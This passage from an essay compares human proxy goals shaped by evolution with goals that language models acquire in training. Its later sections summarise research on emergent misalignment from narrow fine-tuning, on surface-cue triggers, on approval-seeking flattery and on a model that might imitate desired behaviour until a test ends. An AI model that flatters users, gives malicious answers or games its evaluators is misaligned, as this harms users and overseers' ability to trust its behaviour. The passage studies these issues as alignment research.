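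### Other explanations for the same births

The first contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, only about two and a half generations ago. In the invented example above, the average desire for children would have risen by 0.15 standard deviations since then, so a person of average desire today would want children more strongly than 56% of people did in 1960. No survey could separate so small a shift from changes in what people think is respectable to say.

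Culture has changed much more over the same period. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had roughly a fifth fewer children than those born in the 1940s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, so many children of religious parents did not keep their parents' outlook.

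Families also pass on norms about how many children to have, and simply comparing parents with their children can't separate these norms from genes. The correlation between parents' and children's family sizes has always been modest. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites early figures of between 0.04 and 0.21 for the British upper classes. If selection were making inherited desires more important, one might expect the link to strengthen, and several studies did find this for people born up to the middle of the twentieth century. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France the link weakened by half between women born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s, after controlling for social and economic background.

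Genes can also raise the number of births without affecting how much people want children. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* describes a search through the DNA of 785,604 Europeans that found 43 regions linked to how many children people have or to childlessness. The regions were associated with age at puberty, first birth and menopause, with sex hormones, and with endometriosis, a disease that can cause infertility. The most easily detected variants therefore seem to act largely on the body. A desire influenced by thousands of variants with tiny effects would be much harder to find this way.

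Genetic variants might also affect family size through schooling. People with more of the variants associated with large families tend to spend fewer years in education, so a variant that makes somebody bored at school might lead to an early first baby and a larger family. Miller and colleagues found no genetic variation associated with people's educational intentions, which is some evidence against this, but years of schooling depend on more than intentions. Impulsiveness could have a similar effect. Nearly half of all pregnancies worldwide are still unintended, and a variant that makes people careless with contraception could spread without any change in their desire for children.

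### Wanting a baby and wanting descendants

Even where genes do act through desire, most of the evidence concerns the wish to have and raise children, which is different from an explicit goal of reproducing. A woman who loves babies may want three because she looks forward to holding them, and stop there because she has no energy for a fourth. If she can't conceive, an adopted baby may satisfy her. A woman who wanted as many surviving descendants as possible would see little point in adopting unless it helped her relatives, and she would care about descendants she never met.

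Commenters on the post by So8res argued about this difference. Shoshannah Tekofsky wrote that she knows people who make all their major life decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. She expects that within a few generations everybody alive will descend from people who wanted children regardless of their sex drive. Ben Pace replied that a woman maximising her fitness could have her eggs removed and find other women to carry them, which might give her 50 to 100 children. Tekofsky objected that society would punish anyone who tried this, and perhaps her children too. Her objection is fair for surrogacy on that scale, but Thomas Kwa noted that the average woman who wants to raise children well doesn't donate eggs either, or ask her male relatives to donate sperm.

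Contraception mainly creates selection for whatever leads people to have and raise babies, such as a stronger liking for babies, religious devotion or a dislike of the pill. Genes can probably strengthen a liking for babies without relying on the concept of a descendant. An explicit goal of having descendants would add an advantage only if it led people to do things that a liking for babies doesn't, such as donating eggs or sperm, or having a sixth child they didn't expect to enjoy.

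### Findings that would separate the two explanations

People may lack an explicit goal of leaving descendants because it brought no advantage or because genes can't influence it. To find out which, researchers would have to measure that goal separately from fondness for babies. They could ask a large number of young adults how much they look forward to raising a child and how much they value genetic descendants they will never meet. Whether participants would donate eggs or sperm without payment, purely to have more descendants, would be a useful check on their answers. The researchers would then follow them until they had finished having children. Comparing siblings would help to rule out family norms, because chance decides which of their parents' genetic variants each sibling inherits.

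If inherited differences between siblings predicted how much they valued unseen descendants, even among those equally fond of babies, religious and educated, then genes could influence something close to an explicit goal. It would then be hard to explain the goal's rarity by saying that genes could not influence it. The case that it was rare because it gave no advantage would be even stronger if the same variants were associated with more children today but had made no difference in populations without birth control. Researchers might be able to check this with DNA from people whose family sizes appear in old parish registers. They would also have to repeat the work in several countries, because Tropf and colleagues found that little of the genetic influence on family size was shared across countries.

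Lack of genetic access would look more likely if people who valued unseen descendants had more children, but inherited differences explained none of the variation in how much people valued them. This result would be most convincing if genes clearly affected fondness for babies in the same sample, because that would show the study could detect genetic influence on a desire. If valuing unseen descendants brought no extra children even now, the study would provide little evidence about access, because selection would not favour the goal even if genes could influence it.

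If people became genetically fonder of babies over the next ten or twenty generations, that would confirm much of Aarssen's prediction. It would also suggest that this fondness did not evolve to be stronger earlier because a stronger form brought no advantage. It would not show whether genes can influence a wish for descendants as such, because fondness for babies could increase either way.

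## Did proxy goals arise because drives came before intellect?

According to the drive-first explanation, humans have proxy goals because their drives evolved before their intellect. Animals have had something like hunger for hundreds of millions of years, while the ability to reason about grandchildren is probably no more than several hundred thousand years old. Drives evolved in animals that could not represent or reason about reproductive success, and when reasoning appeared, it served the drives that were already there. If this order was the cause, language models might turn out quite differently, because they acquire many concepts before their goals.

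### Eating before understanding

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes an animal that can't plan. Eating sugary food in autumn helps it survive the winter and have young the next summer. Since the animal can't foresee this, a desire for young wouldn't help it decide whether to eat an apple, but a sweet taste would, because it comes with the first bite. Natural selection built up many such rewards, for things like building nests, scaring off competitors and helping siblings.

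When hominins began to reason about many subjects, they already wanted many things. A forager who could work out how to reach more apples benefited at once, without a new goal. Yudkowsky calls this change a "relatively simple hack" compared with building a mind that aims at fitness. The explanation is strongest when we add that every later improvement in planning made the old drives work better, which left less for a new goal to improve.

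Yudkowsky and Soares return to the argument in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A squirrel that hid nuts in order to reproduce would have to understand winter, hunger and mating, and how they are connected. Its ancestors had to survive many winters before any of them could have understood such things, but an urge to bury nuts required no understanding. (It doesn't work especially well, either. Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies in which squirrels failed to recover 70% or more of their nuts.)

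They explain the human taste for junk food in the same way. For people to want nutrition itself, genes would have had to supply a concept of health, knowledge of how healthy foods taste, and a link between that knowledge and what people want to eat. A liking for sugar required only a link between taste and an existing reward system.

This account convincingly explains why the liking for sugar came first. It explains less well why so little changed once people could notice that some foods left them weak. The argument about taste also doesn't depend on drives having come before intellect, because if genes can shape a taste bud more easily than they can shape a concept, that would be just as true in a species that had been intelligent from the beginning.

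### If intellect had come first

In any species, at least some drives have to evolve before much intellect does. However much an animal understood, without drives it would lie still until it starved. The adult human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and selection would not maintain an organ that uses so much energy if it made no difference to behaviour.

A milder and more useful counterfactual is a hominin who can reason as well as a modern forager but has only a few drives, such as hunger, thirst, lust and a dislike of pain, and feels nothing in particular for babies. In her species, a wish for descendants would bring a much larger advantage than it did in ours, because without it she might abandon her newborn. To this extent, the order in which drives and intellect evolved matters. Our ancestors were already fond of their babies when they became able to form the more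 abstract wish, so they had less to gain from it.

But a fondness for babies' faces would also solve her problem, and genes could probably produce it more easily. Her children would still be born without her concepts, and she would predict grandchildren no better than we do. The table changes one condition at a time to separate the order in which drives and intellect evolved from the other conditions that accompanied it in human evolution.

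| If only this had been different | Likely effect on human goals |
|---|---|
| Intellect evolved before most drives | New drives would still respond mostly to cues, with fewer old drives beside them |
| People could reliably predict distant consequences | Proxy goals would bring less advantage, though harmless ones could persist |
| Genes could reach the concept of a descendant | Selection could strengthen the wish for descendants wherever that changed behaviour |
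| Selection acted on motives and not only on results | A person who wanted descendants could outdo one who behaved the same way for other reasons |

Nobody can rerun human evolution with intellect coming first, but Singh and colleagues' simulated agents had no older drives and still did best with a proxy reward that penalised thirst. In Sorg and colleagues' experiment, better planning removed the advantage of proxy rewards, so the cause there was limited reasoning rather than evolutionary history. However, each agent had its reward before it had learned anything about its world, so drives still came before knowledge within each agent's life.

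### Motives that appeared late in human evolution

If proxy goals arose only because drives came before intellect, motives that evolved after our ancestors could reason should be aimed more directly at fitness than hunger is. Several human motives seem fairly new, although their dates are very uncertain.

Chimpanzees and bonobos don't form lasting pairs, so our ancestors probably began to do so after the human lineage split from theirs, some six or seven million years ago. The anthropologist Owen Lovejoy argued from the small canine teeth of *Ardipithecus* males that pair bonding already existed 4.4 million years ago. Others prefer a date within the last two million years, when the difference in size between men and women seems to have narrowed. Romantic love depends on things like a particular person's company, touch and smell. People fall in love with partners who they know can't have children,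 and couples often remain devoted long after their childbearing years. But if Lovejoy is right, pair bonding is older than large brains, so it is little help in deciding whether human drives have proxy goals because they came before intellect.

Prestige is a better case. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished it from dominance. Other apes defer mainly to individuals who could hurt them, whereas people also defer to those whose skill or knowledge they admire. Henrich and Gil-White proposed that this deference to skill and knowledge evolved once people had a lot to learn from one another, with admirers showing a skilled hunter respect, for example, in exchange for the chance to watch him. That could have begun with early stone tools or more than a million years later.

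Children seem to identify such people by watching where others look. Maciej Chudek and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds two adults, one of whom bystanders watched for ten seconds. The odds that a child would copy that adult were more than twice the odds for the other, although the children had no evidence that she knew more. Wanting prestige for oneself was also a reasonable proxy for fitness. Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined studies of 33 nonindustrial societies and found a correlation of 0.19 between men's status and their reproductive success. People now seek the same admiration through chess ratings and follower counts, which are much less closely related to how many children they raise.

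People also internalise norms, meaning they come to want to follow a rule even when nobody would catch them breaking it. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some pointless steps in the demonstration. When the box was transparent and they could see which steps did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly skipped those steps, but the children still copied them. In an experiment by Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues, three-year-olds protested when a puppet broke the rules of a game the children had just learned.

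The motive to follow moral norms is probably the most informative about whether drives came before intellect. Michael Tomasello dates group-wide norms to roughly 150,000 years ago, while Richard Wrangham puts the origins of human moral psychology at 300,000 years ago or more. No fossils directly support either date, but both fall in a period when people could already plan, and perhaps talk. The motive can also attach to very abstract ideas that each person has to learn, such as honesty or ritual purity.

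Yet people acquire these ideas from what respected members of their community do and punish, and the ideas need not favour reproduction. A monk who sincerely keeps a vow of celibacy, for example, has fully internalised a norm that stops him from reproducing. In 2003, Herbert Gintis used a mathematical model to show how selection could still favour the capacity to internalise norms. If most of a community's norms are useful, a child who absorbs them benefits on average, even though a few are harmful.

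Evolution did eventually produce a way for people to want learned ideas for their own sake, but cues from other people determine which ideas they want. The fact that drives evolved before intellect therefore can't alone explain why human motives are proxies. A defender of the drive-first explanation could reply that even new motives had to use an old reward system. Pair bonding, for example, seems to involve some of the same hormones as the much older bond between mothers and infants. This is a fair point, but it concerns which existing mechanisms genes could build on, and that could matter regardless of when reasoning appeared.

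### Concepts before goals in language models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. After pretraining, the model can explain kindness, nutrition or inclusive fitness. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on particular examples or rewards so that it behaves as they want.

A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. To find out how it represents a character trait such as evil, researchers can have it write some answers as an evil character and others as a harmless one, then compare the two sets of activations:

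persona vector = average activations for evil answers − average activations for harmless answers

If they then add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes, its answers become more evil. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the procedure requires only a plain-language description of the trait. Genes have no comparable way to find an idea in a person's brain.

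These directions form very early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 versions of the model OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. They could extract usable persona vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and those vectors still changed the behaviour of the fully fine-tuned model. The vector for evil reached its full effect early, but the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The method works only once a model can write coherently, so the representations may form even earlier.

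*Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* bases a proposal on this order. It argues that fine-tuning strengthens whatever processes in the model produced the output that the developers liked. If developers first prompt the model to write as a very kind person, and then reward answers such a person would give, they may strengthen its existing concept of kindness. The commenter who raised the example of grandchildren agrees that far fewer steps separate a model's parameters from its concepts than separate a genome from a human thought, but still expects training to produce a collection of unreliable proxies.

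### When narrow training changes broad traits

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without saying so. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to people who said they were bored. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same broad misalignment by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, while good advice on those subjects didn't produce it. Reinforcement learning also made a reasoning model, o3-mini, broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify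 because the model already has a representation of it.

They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

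A calculation shows why a few bad answers might lead a model to adopt a whole character. Suppose a text contains 99 well-meaning advisers for every malicious one, and that well-meaning advisers give harmful advice 1% of the time and malicious ones 90% of the time. If an unknown adviser gives one harmful answer, the odds that he is malicious rise from 1:99 to 90:99. A second harmful answer raises them to 8,100:99, a probability of about 99%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but a model can make thousands of harmful answers more likely through one change, by writing as the malicious character, who also has opinions about power and human beings. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the change as a shift along the "evil" direction, which is more efficient than learning the narrow task separately.

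Smaller models show a similar pattern. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, using 5,400 examples per subject. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice. Turning up a single feature in Gemma 3 27B, without training it on bad advice, made 62% of its answers misaligned. Turning up features chosen at random from those that had shifted most had almost no effect.

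Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the important features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. So whether training brings out a trait depends on the form of the examples as well as their subject.

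Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, in which narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues' results count against a simple version of this, because fine-tuning on bad advice made a GPT-4o that had never had safety training about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But in their reinforcement learning experiments, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than models with it, so safety training may offer some protection.

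The effect also varies widely between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect a general loss of ability, and Qwen may have hardly changed because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Model size made no clear difference. Domingues and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

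What a model has learned before fine-tuning seems to matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviours, 15 standing instructions and two base models. Models trained to mention goblins under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned them under many other instructions, while training under some less ordinary instructions kept the habit confined to those instructions. The further an instruction moved the model's activations from those of its default persona, the more confined the new habit was to that instruction (average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two base models).

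### Surface cues in fine-tuned models

A model that learns concepts first can still depend on cues. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When the code made up 20% of the examples, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when the models were told to format their answers to the same questions like Python code, 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

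Another of their models was trained on ordinary recipes and on fish recipes that contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 9% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. These models could presumably have explained the difference between a recipe and a trip, but whether they behaved badly still depended partly on the mention of fish.

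Surface features can also make a repair look better than it is. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on good and bad financial advice. At first, the good advice seemed to realign the model so well that more bad advice had no effect. But the good answers were much longer, and after the researchers made the lengths similar, the bad advice could misalign the model again. The experiments therefore show that training can reach a broad concept quite easily, but it is much less clear that it can do so under all conditions.

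### Reaching the wrong concept

A language model may understand helpfulness very well and still learn to aim at something else. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that training data often fits both "do what really helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped". Suppose users rate 1,000 pairs of answers, preferring the more helpful answer in 970 pairs and flattery in the other 30. A model that always tries to help will match the ratings 970 times, while one that seeks approval can match all 1,000. Training on the ratings will therefore favour seeking approval, however well the model understands the difference.

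If users preferred the more helpful answer every time, their ratings would not favour either goal. The result would then depend on which goal was easier to strengthen, given the model's earlier learning and the training method. Likewise, natural selection could not favour one motive over another when both led foragers to make the same choices. Developing intellect before drives makes concepts more readily available as goals, but training still acts on what the model does.

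Yudkowsky and Soares think that current models have learned to seek approval, and cite chatbots that flattered users so much that they encouraged psychosis. A commenter on *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* uses the term "pseudo-kindness" for any goal that looks like kindness in current models but would have different results if a superintelligence pursued it. One example is producing text that users would rate as kind. The post's author replies that a model so good at predicting people must have a detailed concept of kindness, but agrees that even a small error in that concept could be fatal in a very powerful system.

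The author therefore suggests aiming mainly at corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct the system. A system that had learned this only roughly might still refuse to take drastic steps without permission, which would give its developers time to improve it. The commenter answers that a system could also learn something that only resembles corrigibility. Neither has an experiment that could settle this, since they disagree about systems much more capable than today's.

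The post also suggests why order within training might matter. A very capable model could work out which answers its developers want and give them for some unrelated reason, and training would then strengthen that reasoning instead of kindness. Ideally, then, the model would learn concepts first, then good motives while it is still too weak to reason this way, and gain most of its intelligence last.

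### Breeding as a closer comparison

Unlike natural selection, AI developers and animal breeders intend to produce a particular kind of mind. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, has long thought that this weakens the comparison with evolution. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he says that people could probably breed animals somewhat more intelligent than humans that were also friendly and docile. He also answers the argument that safe AI is a small target among all possible programs by noting that any working AI is too.

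Christiano made the comparison more explicit in 2022. He expected that humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility would very likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. If the most intelligent of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might not fail until human abilities were far beyond their current level. He described this conclusion as tentative.

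*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue by Zack M. Davis, discusses two cases in which selective breeding went wrong. Doomimir, the pessimist, mentions farmers who bred from the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop and got aggressive birds that made their neighbours less productive. He also mentions experimenters who selected insects for small populations and got insects that ate larvae, rather than insects that bred less. Simplicia, the optimist, replies that these breeders hadn't thought carefully about what they were selecting for.

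A better choice of target solved the problem in hens, at least. In the 1990s, the geneticist William Muir selected birds by the performance of whole groups sharing a cage, so a hen no longer gained by harming its cagemates. Yearly deaths in his line fell from 68% to about 9% in two generations. But dead hens are much easier to count than cases in which an AI system gave good advice for the wrong reason.

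Simplicia also argues that developers can supervise a model far more closely than evolution supervised humans. Selection depended only on which gene variants became more common, while a language model learns from billions of examples of what it should produce. She adds that if we can say farmers breed cows for milk, we should also say that nature selected humans for mating, hunting and making allies, which are much closer to what people want. Doomimir replies that after learning from examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning, which makes it seem good to the people judging it.

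Tigers illustrate that danger. Their orange coats are conspicuous to us, but deer can't easily distinguish orange from green, so a tiger can look well hidden to a deer. A model could likewise satisfy its evaluators in every respect they can detect and still be badly wrong in another. This objection is strongest where the evaluators understand the behaviour least. It is weaker for friendliness in dogs, since people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and owners soon notice if one bites.

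Breeding doesn't remove proxy goals, either. Belyaev's foxes became attached to keepers they could see and smell. Border collies like to stalk and circle moving animals whether or not this helps a farmer, and a collie without sheep may try to herd children or cars. These animals had drives long before anyone bred them and have never understood what breeders want. Their drives are useful mainly because breeders chose the cues and kept correcting the results. A collie can't work out what its breeder is looking for and imitate it until the test is over, but a language model that learned about people and their tests before it acquired its goals might be able to.
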